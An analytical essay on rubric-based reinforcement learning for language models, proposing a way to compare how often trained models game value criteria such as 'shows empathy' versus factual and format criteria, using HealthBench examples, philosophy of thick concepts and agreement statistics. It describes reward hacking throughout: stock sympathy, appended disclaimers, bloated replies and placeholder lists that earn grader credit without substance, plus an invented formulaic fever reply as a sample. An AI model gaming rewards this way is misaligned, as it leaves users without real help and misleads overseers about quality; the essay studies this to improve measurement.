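# Comparing how often AI models game value criteria and how often they game factual and format criteria

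## Rubric training and the dispute over formulaic answers

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a procedure assigns the response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The procedure can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run code against tests, but no such test exists for medical advice or for a reply to somebody in distress. For these tasks, developers use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "cites the correct dosage" or "shows empathy", and a second language model checks whether the response meets each one.

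Models trained this way get better at earning points, but part of the improvement comes from responses that earn a point without doing what the criterion asks for. An easily recognized example is a health answer that opens with a stock phrase of sympathy and closes with a stock disclaimer. One interpretation is that a checklist cannot capture a quality like empathy. Another is that the same problem arises whenever a model is trained to raise an imperfect score, whatever the score measures.

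### From a rubric to a reward

Before rubrics, developers usually trained models on open-ended tasks with a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer and then scores new answers. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists its drawbacks: it needs a lot of preference data, it can learn to favor length and formatting, and it combines every aspect of quality into one label, so developers lose control over exactly what they reward. A rubric lists those aspects as separate criteria.

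Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the version that later papers treat as standard. For each of some 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers converted the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then acted as the training grader, the model whose verdicts supply the reward during training. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the grader returns a verdict *g* of 1 (met) or 0 (not met) on each of the *K* criteria, and the reward is the normalized weighted sum

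$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*. The result lies between 0 and 1, and dividing by the total weight makes long and short rubrics comparable. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle these by crediting the response with the absolute value of the weight whenever the grader finds the fault absent.

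The variable $g_k$ is the grader's verdict on the response, and the formula has no term for whether the verdict is right.

(Gunjal and colleagues also tried handing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better in their tests. A single rating leaves no verdict on any one criterion, so a comparison between kinds of criteria needs the weighted sum.)

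The last step is to update the policy, the model being trained. In Gunjal and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization, shifts the policy toward the responses that scored above the group's average, so only differences within the group matter. Suppose that 3 of the 16 responses open with a sympathetic phrase and the grader gives only those three credit for "shows empathy." Other things equal, the phrase becomes more common. Once all 16 responses contain it, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but it persists because a response that drops it would score below the average.

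Rubrics have since spread to tasks with checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use in mathematics, where a rubric can penalize bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### HealthBench as a source of criteria

Many of the criteria in this debate come from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how language models handle health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric, with just under ten criteria on average. The scenarios are synthetic and use no real patient data.

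*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses HealthBench's original grading procedure. A grader model (GPT-4.1 in the original) marks each criterion separately as true or false. The score is the sum of points for all criteria marked true, divided by the sum of the positive points, with anything below 0 raised to 0. HealthBench began as an evaluation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cite it in their 2026 model documentation, but its rubrics can also serve as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained one of their models on the physicians' own criteria for 3,500 HealthBench prompts.

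Each criterion has a tag for one of five axes. Accuracy means factual correctness, including honest signals of uncertainty. Completeness means including everything essential. Context awareness means fitting the response to the user's role, region and earlier messages, and asking for missing details. Communication quality means clear, well-structured prose at the right technical level. Instruction following means doing what the user asked, such as using a requested format.

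The criteria are more specific than the axes suggest. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several from a case in which a clinician describes a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint while their blood pressure drops. A response earns 8 points for giving specific dosing for factor replacement (the missing clotting protein) and 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It earns 10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences, a criterion that covers both content and position. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. An answer that mentions fluids but gives no dose and never says to call for help gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25 on these four criteria, and the score is 0. A rubric for a different conversation, about an unexplained headache, gives 5 points for "appropriate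 hedging", which is much less specific than a dose.

HealthBench is less obviously a source for criteria like "shows empathy". Such a criterion would fit best under the communication axis, but Ravichandran and colleagues describe that axis in terms of clarity and don't mention warmth, so "shows empathy" is an illustration here, not a quotation from HealthBench. Similar wording does appear in other medical rubrics. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for assistants that talk to patients, gives its lowest mark for conversational quality to an assistant that is "overtly judgmental" about the patient's choices. Within HealthBench, the place to look for such criteria would be the 610 conversations that Flathers and colleagues' clinicians identified as relevant to mental health.

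HealthBench also includes human verdicts, which matter for any measurement of gaming. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 yes-or-no judgments in which 186 physicians applied 34 shared "consensus" criteria to model responses. The physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases.

### What a formulaic answer looks like

An invented case shows the symptom. A mother writes that her four-year-old, who weighs 16 kg, has a temperature of 39 °C. She asks how much paracetamol to give. She adds that her older son had a seizure during a fever last winter and that she cannot stop watching this one breathe. The model replies:

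> I'm so sorry to hear that you're going through this. It must be very stressful. Fever is common in young children and usually means that the body is fighting an infection. Paracetamol can help, and the right dose depends on your child's weight, so please follow the instructions on the package. Offer plenty of fluids and let your child rest. This information is for general purposes only and does not replace professional medical advice. Please speak to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation.

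Here is a small rubric for it, with verdicts from a training grader and a more careful reader. The weights and verdicts are also invented, but the third criterion is a real HealthBench item that Mahmoud and colleagues quote.

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose for this child: 240 mg, at most four times in 24 hours | 8 | not met | not met |
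| Shows empathy with the mother's worry | 5 | met | not met |
| Advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation | 4 | met | met |
| Uses no more than 150 words | 3 | met | met |
| Reward | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 7/20 = 0.35 |

The careful reader withholds the empathy point because the opening would fit any message and the reply ignores what the mother said frightened her. A still more generous grader might also accept "the right dose depends on your child's weight" as a statement of the dose. The reply would then earn a reward of 1.00 without giving the dose or responding to her fear.

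The disclaimer is slightly different because it does literally meet its criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy such criteria by appending boilerplate. In their classification, safety disclaimers carry 18.6% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics.

Real replies from rubric-trained models can be much longer than the invented one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a policy that answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters.

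### Two explanations

The special-resistance reading attributes the problem to the value word. "Empathetic" is a thick value term, meaning that it both describes a response and praises it. What makes a reply empathetic depends on who wrote the message and what they are afraid of, and on this view no list of descriptive checks ("names the user's feeling", "avoids blame") picks out all and only the empathetic replies. Any checklist, or any grader that works as if it had one, therefore leaves a gap between passing the checks and being empathetic, and training leads the model to exploit it. A dose leaves no comparable gap, because a check can specify the correct answer exactly, such as 240 mg.

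On the generic Goodhart reading, value criteria get gamed for the same reason as dosage criteria and word limits. The sympathetic opening and the sentence about the package instructions are both easy to write, and a fallible grader may credit them. Training that rewards that credit will produce more of both.

The name comes from Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the law applies more generally. People choose a measure because it agrees with their goal in the cases they have seen. Optimization then searches for cases where the measure is high, including some where the goal isn't met. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics "remain proxy objectives", however much structure they add. Training teaches the policy to pass the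 rubric as the training grader applies it, which can go wrong in two ways. The grader can misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion, and an answer can meet every criterion without being good, since no rubric lists everything that matters. Only the first problem can be tied to a particular criterion, so a comparison between kinds of criteria can use only that one.

The dispute matters in practice to rubric writers, because many of them already try to remove value words. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that builds medical rubrics from clinicians' preferences, instructs its rubric-editing model to write observable criteria and to avoid "be empathetic/clear/accurate" unless concrete elements support the word. If the special-resistance reading is right, this kind of rewriting loses part of what "empathetic" means, no matter how well the model does it. But the list also includes "accurate", so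 the project treats a bare demand for accuracy as just as uncheckable as a bare demand for empathy, which fits the generic reading better.

### The proposed measurement

The proposal is to count. Train a model on rubrics that mix value criteria with factual and format criteria. After training, collect the criteria that the training grader marks as met, and obtain a reference judgment on each: a verdict from stronger models or human experts that plays no part in the training. Where the reference judgment is "not met", the training grader has given false credit. In its simplest form, the gaming rate for one kind of criterion is

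$$\frac{\text{false credits on criteria of that kind}}{\text{all credits from the training grader on criteria of that kind}}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the grader credits 1,000 value criteria and 1,000 factual criteria. If the reference judgment rejects 300 of the value criteria and 150 of the factual criteria, the rates are 30% and 15%.

A higher rate on value criteria, as in this example, is meant to show that value words are hard to break into checks. Equal rates are meant to show that any measure gets gamed when it is optimized, whether or not it concerns values. The proposal covers a lower rate on value criteria in less detail, though that result would be hard to reconcile with the first interpretation. Neither inference is safe as it stands, because a grader that is lenient on vague criteria would produce the 30% and the 15% before any training. The simple ratio doesn't distinguish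 that case from one where a model has learned to exploit a lenient grader.

No study designed to make this comparison has turned up so far, though one may exist, since papers on rubric rewards now appear every month. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest. They track the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejects. They also separately sort criteria into categories such as specific assertions, safety disclaimers, and style and communication, but have no category for value criteria. They report the rejected share for whole training runs, not by category, and their main division is between things a response should contain and things it should avoid.

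## Telling value, factual and format criteria apart

Counting false credits by kind requires first classifying each criterion as value, factual or format. This is easy for "states 240 mg", "uses no more than 150 words" and "shows empathy", but much harder for "uses clear, jargon-free language". Reclassifying enough criteria like that one could change which group has the higher gaming rate.

### Thick concepts, and two meanings of "thin"

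The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he held that these concepts are "guided by the world", since whether an act was brutal depends on what happened. He also held that they are "action-guiding", since the fact that an act would be brutal usually gives somebody a reason not to do it.

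To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put herself ahead of others, so plenty of bad acts aren't selfish. "Empathetic" also combines a judgment with a description. A reply can be good because it is short, correct or funny, but it is empathetic only if it responds to what somebody feels.

Philosophers contrast thick concepts with thin ones, such as good, bad, right and ought, which evaluate while describing very little. In a comparison of rubric criteria, though, "thin" tends to mean purely descriptive, so "states 500 mg twice daily" would be a thin criterion. Most philosophers would not call it thin, because they use the word for the most purely evaluative terms. A few writers do call words like "red" and "grass" thin, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* warns readers about this usage. "Descriptive" is a safer word for the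 dosage criterion. A rubric can also contain criteria that are thin in the philosophers' sense, such as "gives a good answer". These are value criteria too, but they belong in a separate group because they give a grader almost nothing to look for.

The line between thick and descriptive terms is blurry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "honest" as a word that may not fall definitely on either side, which makes honesty an awkward standard example of a value criterion. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that "fair", "just" and "consent" are also hard to classify as either thick or thin, and Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees. Philosophers also disagree about whether the praise in a word like "generous" is part of its meaning or only something people normally convey by using it. People who sort criteria can leave that question open, because they can notice the evaluation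 either way.

An example from that dispute can serve as a test. "Sue is generous and not good in any way" sounds wrong, and so does "this reply is empathetic and not good in any way". "This reply states 500 mg twice daily and is not good in any way" sounds fine, since the dose might be for the wrong drug. For faults, the test sentence ends in "not bad in any way". The test is rough, because Ebenezer Scrooge could say the sentence about Sue without sounding odd, and anything people want from a medical answer will sound a little strange next to "not good in any way". When in doubt, it helps to look for a worthless reply that meets the criterion. If one obviously exists, the criterion is probably descriptive.

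### Evaluative does not mean vague

A criterion is vague when it has borderline cases, meaning replies for which a competent reader who knows all the facts still couldn't say whether the criterion applies. "Shows empathy" is both vague and evaluative, but it isn't necessarily vague because it evaluates. A criterion can have either property without the other, as the following grid shows.

| | Vague | Fairly precise |
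|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "shows empathy" | "does not blame the patient for the injury" |
| Descriptive | "gives a fairly detailed history" | "states 500 mg twice daily" |

A rubric for referral letters might include the criterion "gives a fairly detailed history". This wording contains no praise, since a very detailed letter can still be useless. But nobody can say how many past illnesses a history must cover to be fairly detailed, so a grader has as much room to be generous as when grading empathy.

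The blame criterion is the most debatable entry. Someone could object that it is descriptive, since a reader only has to report whether the reply blames the patient. But "the wrist broke because you fell without a guard" can be a plain statement of cause or a reproach, and a reader who calls it blame has decided that it faults the patient. Calling a reply blaming also criticizes the reply, at least in a medical setting. The criterion is in the right-hand column because most replies clearly meet it or clearly fail it. For example, a reply that never mentions the patient's conduct meets it, and one that says "you should have known better" fails it.

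The usual comparison is between "shows empathy" and "states 500 mg twice daily". These criteria differ in both evaluation and precision, so either difference could cause a gap between their gaming rates. Suppose the rates are 30% and 15%, as in the earlier example. If the rate were also 30% for "gives a fairly detailed history" and 15% for the blame criterion, vagueness would explain the whole gap. An experiment would need criteria from all four cells of the grid to tell which difference is responsible.

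Other classifications have the same weakness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) divides test items into objective ones, whose answers are factual or verifiable, and subjective ones, which need contextual interpretation, advice or sensitivity to the user's situation. Human and model judges agreed closely on the objective items. On the subjective healthcare items, the models tended to overlook factors such as whether the user could afford care. But the subjective group combines vagueness, value judgment and dependence on context, so the result can't show which of them caused the oversights.

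Some evidence suggests that evaluative criteria are not always vaguer than factual or format ones. In a check reported in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, 50 items were annotated again without access to the original labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.870 for naturalness, 0.777 for helpfulness, 0.622 for factual accuracy, 0.565 for specificity and 0.506 for response length. Annotators therefore agreed more on whether a reply was helpful than on whether it was accurate. *Autorubric* attributes the low figures for specificity and length to subjectivity, but it is hard to see why helpfulness would be any less subjective.

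These numbers come from a small sample of 50 items. For criteria with ordered scales, such as helpfulness, the calculation also penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, which tends to raise kappa. The length criterion isn't purely descriptive, because annotators had to tell "just right" from "too brief". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "too" can turn any descriptive word into an evaluation, as in "too red". "Not too long" is therefore an evaluative criterion about format, unlike a word limit, which is a format criterion. Even so, naturalness and "too brief" are both evaluative, and they had the highest and lowest agreement.

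Borgohain and Mariathas ran a larger test on HealthBench. They had three language models label the parts of its consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, then checked whether physicians disagreed more where the wording was more normative. They did, but only slightly. Normative wording, word count and reply length together explained 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians split least often on criteria about hedging (19.2% of cases) and more often on criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%), although referrals sound easier to check than good hedging. The three models often disagreed about the labels, which would hide part of any real effect, so the link between normative wording and disagreement is probably stronger than 1.2% suggests, but it would have to be far stronger to justify treating evaluative criteria as vague.

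Value words also mean different things to people with different viewpoints, which is easy to confuse with vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that what counts as "harmful" varies across legitimate viewpoints. Two readers might each draw a sharp line, but in different places. More precise wording can fix the line for one rubric, but this means choosing a viewpoint, and raters who hold another may still disagree with the rubric even when they can apply it.

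### "Shows empathy" is not a decomposition

A whole value criterion, such as "shows empathy", keeps the value word, so the training grader has to apply it with whatever understanding of empathy it has. A decomposed criterion replaces the value word with descriptive checks. The proposed comparison is meant to test whether value words can be broken into such checks, and only decomposed criteria can test that.

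For the mother whose child has a fever, a rubric writer might replace "shows empathy" with four checks:

- names her fear;
- mentions her older son's seizure;
- says which changes in breathing need urgent help;
- does not tell her to calm down.

One possible error is that the grader accepts "given your family's history" as a mention of the seizure. That would be false credit on a descriptive check, the same mistake as accepting "the right dose depends on your child's weight" as a dose, and it wouldn't be evidence about empathy.

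The list might also fail even if the grader gets every verdict right. For example, this reply passes all four checks, but most people would find it cold: "You are afraid because your older son had a seizure. Watching this one will not prevent another. Fast or labored breathing needs urgent help." The rubric writer could add a check against telling parents that their vigilance is pointless, but someone could then write a cold reply that passes all five. Philosophers disagree about whether this process ever has to end, in a debate over shapelessness, the idea that no description picks out exactly the things a thick word applies to.

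Only a reply that passes every check for empathy but is still cold bears on the claim that value words are hard to break into checks. Counting how often replies wrongly get credit for "shows empathy" can't detect this problem, because that criterion has no list of checks to pass. To detect it, someone has to judge the same replies twice, once on each check and once on whether they show empathy overall.

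A defender of the comparison could answer that a grader given the criterion "shows empathy" applies a hidden checklist, perhaps little more than "contains a sympathetic phrase", and this may well be right. But then a high rate of false credit would show that this one grader's checklist is crude, and someone else might still write a good one.

A decomposition can also easily be incomplete. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025) collected 21 questions from four frameworks for assessing supportive conversations, and three experts applied them to 200 conversations. Some questions are close to descriptive checks, such as how far the supporter asked questions and encouraged the other person to elaborate. Others mostly restate the value word. For example, one framework's question for "empathy" is whether the responses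 "demonstrate an understanding of the feelings" of the person sharing the experience.

The experts generally agreed more when a question had a clear marker in the text. The median kappa was 0.69 for encouraging elaboration and 0.77 for giving practical advice, but 0.29 for whether the reply communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. The question about using paraphrase to demonstrate understanding reached only 0.43 despite its visible marker, perhaps because the experts had to judge both the paraphrase and the understanding.

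The result that most complicates counting criteria comes from a framework that splits empathy into nine questions, including whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and seen. Its average agreement was the highest of the four frameworks, at 0.60. But for eight of the nine questions, the experts' answers could largely be predicted from their answers to the rest. The experts seem to have answered nearly the same question several times, yet a gaming comparison would count the nine questions as nine separate criteria.

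Cutting a rubric into smaller pieces therefore doesn't guarantee descriptive checks. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model divided the rubrics for three datasets into 75 "atomic" sub-criteria (for HealthBench it kept the 34 consensus criteria as they were). It could then assign sub-criteria to a program that would check them automatically, but it assigned none. A different model might have found some that a program could check.

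### Four hard cases

Mahmoud and colleagues quote a criterion that requires "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand". The language model that sorted their rubrics classified it as style and communication, but it contains at least three requirements. "Clear" is evaluative and vague. "Jargon-free" is close to a format criterion, since a grader could check the reply against a list of technical terms. Whether a layperson can understand the reply is an empirical question, which a short comprehension test could settle but reading the reply could not. If the whole criterion is counted as format, false credit for "clear" raises the gaming rate for format criteria, and if it is counted as value, easy verdicts on jargon may lower the rate for value criteria. It makes sense to split the criterion before sorting it, or to leave it out.

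The criterion "advises seeing a doctor" only requires that the reply contain that advice, which a reader can confirm without judging whether the user needs a doctor. Advice is about what somebody ought to do, so there is a value judgment in the reply, but not in the criterion. HealthBench's version says "for a proper evaluation", and although "proper" is a value word, deleting it would hardly change which replies pass. This suggests a second question for sorting criteria: does the value word affect the verdict? It plainly does in "advises seeing a doctor when appropriate".

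The criterion isn't factual either, because it doesn't ask for a true statement, and it isn't about format. It needs a fourth group, for required advice. With only three groups, sorters would have to put it in one that doesn't fit, and because safety disclaimers carry so much weight in HealthBench, that choice could decide the outcome of the comparison.

The criterion "Contains no medically incorrect statements" is descriptive, because a blank reply meets it without being good in any way. Unlike a dosage criterion, which gives the grader the correct answer to look for, it requires the grader to find every medical claim in the reply and know whether each one is true. A grading mistake may therefore show only that the grader doesn't know enough medicine.

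People may not apply such criteria literally either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines a similar criterion in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers: "All pertinent facts are included and the response contains no errors." Human ratings on this criterion had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. Model judges using the written criterion agreed poorly with the human ratings (a weighted kappa between 0.16 and 0.30), but agreed better on a criterion about the amount of detail (0.58 to 0.69). The wording accounts for some of this, since "pertinent" calls for a judgment about what the user needs. But people who were supposed to check for errors seem to have largely rated how much they liked the answer. A blanket demand for accuracy should therefore be in a separate category from criteria that name a specific fact.

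Finally, "gives an appropriate dose for this patient" contains a clearly evaluative word. It resembles "this is a good knife", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a case where the type of thing determines the respect in which it is good. Philosophers disagree about whether such phrases work like "cruel" and "kind". For the 16 kg child, a dosing table gives the appropriate dose, so the criterion passes the same replies as "states 240 mg", and a rubric writer can substitute the number.

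For a dying patient on morphine, a higher dose means less pain and fewer hours awake. No table can settle the right dose, because it depends on how much the patient values being awake. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's analysis of courage has the same structure. On their view, a courageous person accepts a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the possible harm, so nobody can apply the word without judging what is good. The same seven words are therefore a factual criterion in one conversation and a value criterion in another, so sorters have to read the conversation as well as the criterion.

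### Sorting criteria with raters

For each criterion, raters should judge separately whether it contains a value word that affects the verdict and how often careful readers would disagree about whether a reply meets it. Asking only whether the criterion is "subjective" would combine these two properties, which the grid keeps separate.

A trial is a better way than opinion to judge whether a criterion is vague. Several people can apply the criterion to replies from the model before training and count how often they disagree. The replies need to include middling ones, because almost any criterion will look precise if the raters see only excellent replies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts were "met", and in 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of that difference is automatic, because near-unanimous cases leave little room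 for disagreement.

A pilot round can catch bad instructions early. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how models clarify scientific problems, the annotator first scored five practice cases, and the researchers reworded the rubric wherever the scores differed from the expected ones. During the main round, the annotator could mark cases as ambiguous and did so for five of the 80. Raters who sort criteria would need that option, plus one for items that aren't usable criteria. One HealthBench item that Mahmoud and colleagues reproduce reads "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy", which seems to be a stray explanatory note. After the pilot, the instructions should stay fixed, and the raters shouldn't see any gaming results until they have finished. Otherwise, someone who expects models to game value criteria more often could unknowingly sort the frequently gamed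 criteria into the value group.

Language models can cheaply do a first pass at sorting the criteria, but human raters should make the final decisions. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) uses a panel of models to find weak spots in written yes-or-no criteria and says that full validation needs diverse human panels. Agreement among models can also mislead. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but did not increase their agreement with people.

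Reports of the sorting should give both the raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the raters use each label. The three models in Borgohain and Mariathas's study agreed 80% of the time. Because they labelled most criteria normative, chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. The study used Fleiss's version of kappa, which handles more than two raters. If the three labels had been equally common, chance would have produced 33%, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70, which is why both figures are needed.

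Claude labelled 91.2% of the criteria normative, GPT 76.3% and Gemini 70.6%, so the size of the value group would depend heavily on which model sorted them. A report should therefore also include each rater's totals and a table showing which labels the raters confused with each other. It should give agreement separately for each kind of criterion too. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), human annotators had an overall kappa of 0.619 with one another, but on one criterion, about keeping a consistent style across a conversation, one annotator's agreement with the model judge was only 0.064. If a single expert supplied the labels, the report should say so, as *SCICONVBENCH* does, because agreement with one expert isn't evidence that a second would agree.

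People sorting the criteria will still disagree about some of them. Assigning those criteria by majority vote would hide the disagreement from anyone reading the gaming rates. It is better to calculate the rates three times, once without the disputed criteria, once with all of them counted as value criteria, and once with all of them counted as factual or format criteria. If the ranking of the groups changes between calculations, it depends on how the disputed criteria are sorted.

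## What counts as gaming a criterion, and how to calculate the rate

After raters sort the criteria, researchers still have to decide which credits count as gaming and what total to divide them by. Either decision can change which group of criteria has the higher gaming rate, even if everyone agrees on the verdicts.

### Mistakes that aren't gaming

One criterion in the fever example reads "States the dose for this child: 240 mg, at most four times in 24 hours." If a reply recommends 400 mg and the training grader marks the criterion as unmet, the model has made a dangerous mistake but earned no credit for it. A gaming rate should leave out honest failures like this one.

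If the grader accepts the 400 mg, the reply earns credit it doesn't deserve. This counts as gaming only if training on such mistakes makes that sort of reply more common, because graders also make mistakes about models that have never trained on their verdicts. A single reply can't show whether training had this effect, so researchers need replies from before and after training.

Partial success is harder to classify. A reply that says "give 240 mg" but leaves out the limit of four doses meets half of the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the reply satisfies every part. Under this rule, a grader that overlooks the missing limit gives false credit, just as it would if it passed a reply with no dose at all. They made an exception for examples. If a criterion asks for ways to save electricity "such as" three listed ones,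 a single one is enough.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the false credits in their training runs by the type of mistake the grader made. In 36% of them, the grader gave credit for a compound criterion when the response met only part of it. In one typical case, the criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, and the grader gave credit for several relevant examples.

Counting partial success as gaming therefore raises the rate for whichever group has more compound criteria. That group is likely to be the factual criteria, which often combine a dose with a frequency and a maximum duration. A value criterion such as "shows empathy" has no parts to count, so the reference judge has to decide how much empathy is enough. One precaution is to let reference judges answer "partly met" and to calculate the rate twice, treating those answers first as met and then as unmet.

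### False credit and hollow compliance

A model can game a criterion in two ways. The first is false credit, where the grader credits a criterion that the reply doesn't meet. The second can be called hollow compliance, where the reply meets the criterion as worded, so the grader is right to credit it, but does so in a way that defeats the criterion's purpose.

| Criterion | False credit | Hollow compliance |
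|---|---|---|
| "Shows empathy" | The reply says "I'm so sorry to hear that" and ignores what frightens the mother | Hard to construct |
| "Names the mother's fear" | The reply says only "this must be a busy time" | The reply names the fear and then scolds her for it |
| "States a dose of 240 mg" | The reply says "the right dose depends on your child's weight" | The reply says "common doses are 120, 180, 240 and 360 mg" |
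| "Uses bullet points" | Almost impossible | The bullets read "Fever", "Fluids" and "Paracetamol", with nothing after them |

Whether the list of doses earns false credit depends on the criterion's wording. The list includes 240 mg along with three other doses, so a grader is right to credit it under "States a dose of 240 mg". If the criterion reads "States the dose for this child", the same list fails, because the mother can't tell which dose is right, and a grader that accepts it gives false credit. A list of doses can also be a helpful answer rather than an attempt to cover all the options. This mother knows that her child weighs 16 kg, so she could find the right dose in a table of doses by weight.

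Format criteria leave very little room for false credit, because anyone who looks at the reply can see whether it has bullet points, and a text search could check some criteria automatically. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One criterion requires that two technical names for the injury each appear at least twice. A text search would detect a missing name, but a model can easily comply by repeating both names in a sentence that adds nothing.

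Models do learn this kind of compliance. Yang and colleagues found that late in ordinary rubric training, replies consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied structural criteria but had little content. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examined publicly released models trained on constraints a program can check. After the training, the models satisfied more constraints but wrote worse responses. The program could have judged every constraint correctly, in which case a count of false credits would have found no gaming.

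Detecting responses that meet a criterion without serving its purpose takes a separate check. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a module to training that ignores the detailed constraints and checks whether the response does what the user wanted. It also uses trap instructions designed to elicit shortcuts, and the results on these don't affect the reward.

The choice of level can determine the result of the comparison in advance. If only false credit counts, format criteria will have a gaming rate near zero whatever the model has learned, so value criteria will almost automatically look worse. If only hollow compliance counts, "shows empathy" will have a rate near zero, because a reply that really is empathetic has done what the rubric writer wanted from that criterion. Such a reply may be so long that the mother never reaches the dose, but that defeats the purpose of a different criterion. Neither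 near-zero rate would be evidence about whether value words are hard to break into checks.

When a criterion is split into smaller checks, a response can pass them all without having the quality they are meant to measure, just as it can with format criteria. For example, the cold reply passed all four checks for empathy.

To count hollow compliance, somebody has to say what each criterion is for. They should write this down before seeing any replies, or a critic could invent a purpose to fit whatever the model did. The purpose also has to be specific to the criterion. If an answer becomes bloated and no criterion mentions length, the bloat can't count toward the rate for any group of criteria.

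### Medical students who say sorry for marks

People also learn to satisfy criteria about empathy. Medical schools test clinical skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of short stations, often with an actor playing the patient and an examiner filling in a checklist. Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020), in *‘I’m sorry to hear that’*, interviewed 19 physician associate students at two UK medical schools. The students said that they used stock sympathy in these examinations to tick a box. One recalled negative feedback in a practice examination for showing no empathy, in a situation where they wouldn't have shown any. The researchers coined the term "empathic dissonance" for the discomfort of making insincere empathic statements.

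Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy in Medical Education*, heard much the same from 13 senior medical students and 9 tutors. The students said a rote statement was enough to earn the marks, whether or not they meant it. These small interview studies didn't include an analysis of mark sheets, so they show what students believe earns marks but not how often it does. *Scenes, symbols and social roles*, which reports on observed examinations, describes a simulated patient who revealed a death in the family and got "minimal lip-service" and little eye contact.

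Whether the student's phrase is false credit or hollow compliance depends on the mark scheme. If the scheme requires an empathic statement, "I'm sorry to hear that" is hollow compliance. Laughey, Brown and Finn discuss a consultation guide that comes close to this, recommending at least one empathic statement in every encounter. If the scheme requires the student to show empathy, an examiner who credits the phrase alone has probably given false credit. But "show" could also mean "display the usual signs of", in which case the phrase meets the requirement. A rubric for a model has the same ambiguity, so reference judges need to know which meaning applies before they start.

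The students' discomfort also raises a question about sincerity. If two candidates said the same words in the same tone and only one meant them, an examiner would have to give both the same mark. Medical educators still have reasons to care whether candidates are sincere, because the candidates will go on to treat real patients. Laughey, Brown and Finn cite earlier research in which simulated patients found hollow statements easy to detect, and they worry that faking empathy makes clinicians less satisfied with their work.

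Sincerity in this sense can't be part of a criterion for a language model. There is no accepted way to establish whether a model feels anything, so a strict reference judge would have to reject every credit for "shows empathy". The gaming rate for that criterion would be 100% by definition, both before and after training.

The students also complained that the phrase often took the place of attention, and this complaint does carry over to models. Their examples of real empathy included clinicians who listened, crouched to a patient's level or stayed behind to explain the treatment. *Part one: conceptualizing clinical empathy* points out that one person can visibly pick up on another's sadness without understanding what it is about. It defines clinical empathy as engaged curiosity, in which the clinician tries to understand the patient. A reader can look for signs of understanding in a text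 without deciding whether the writer felt anything.

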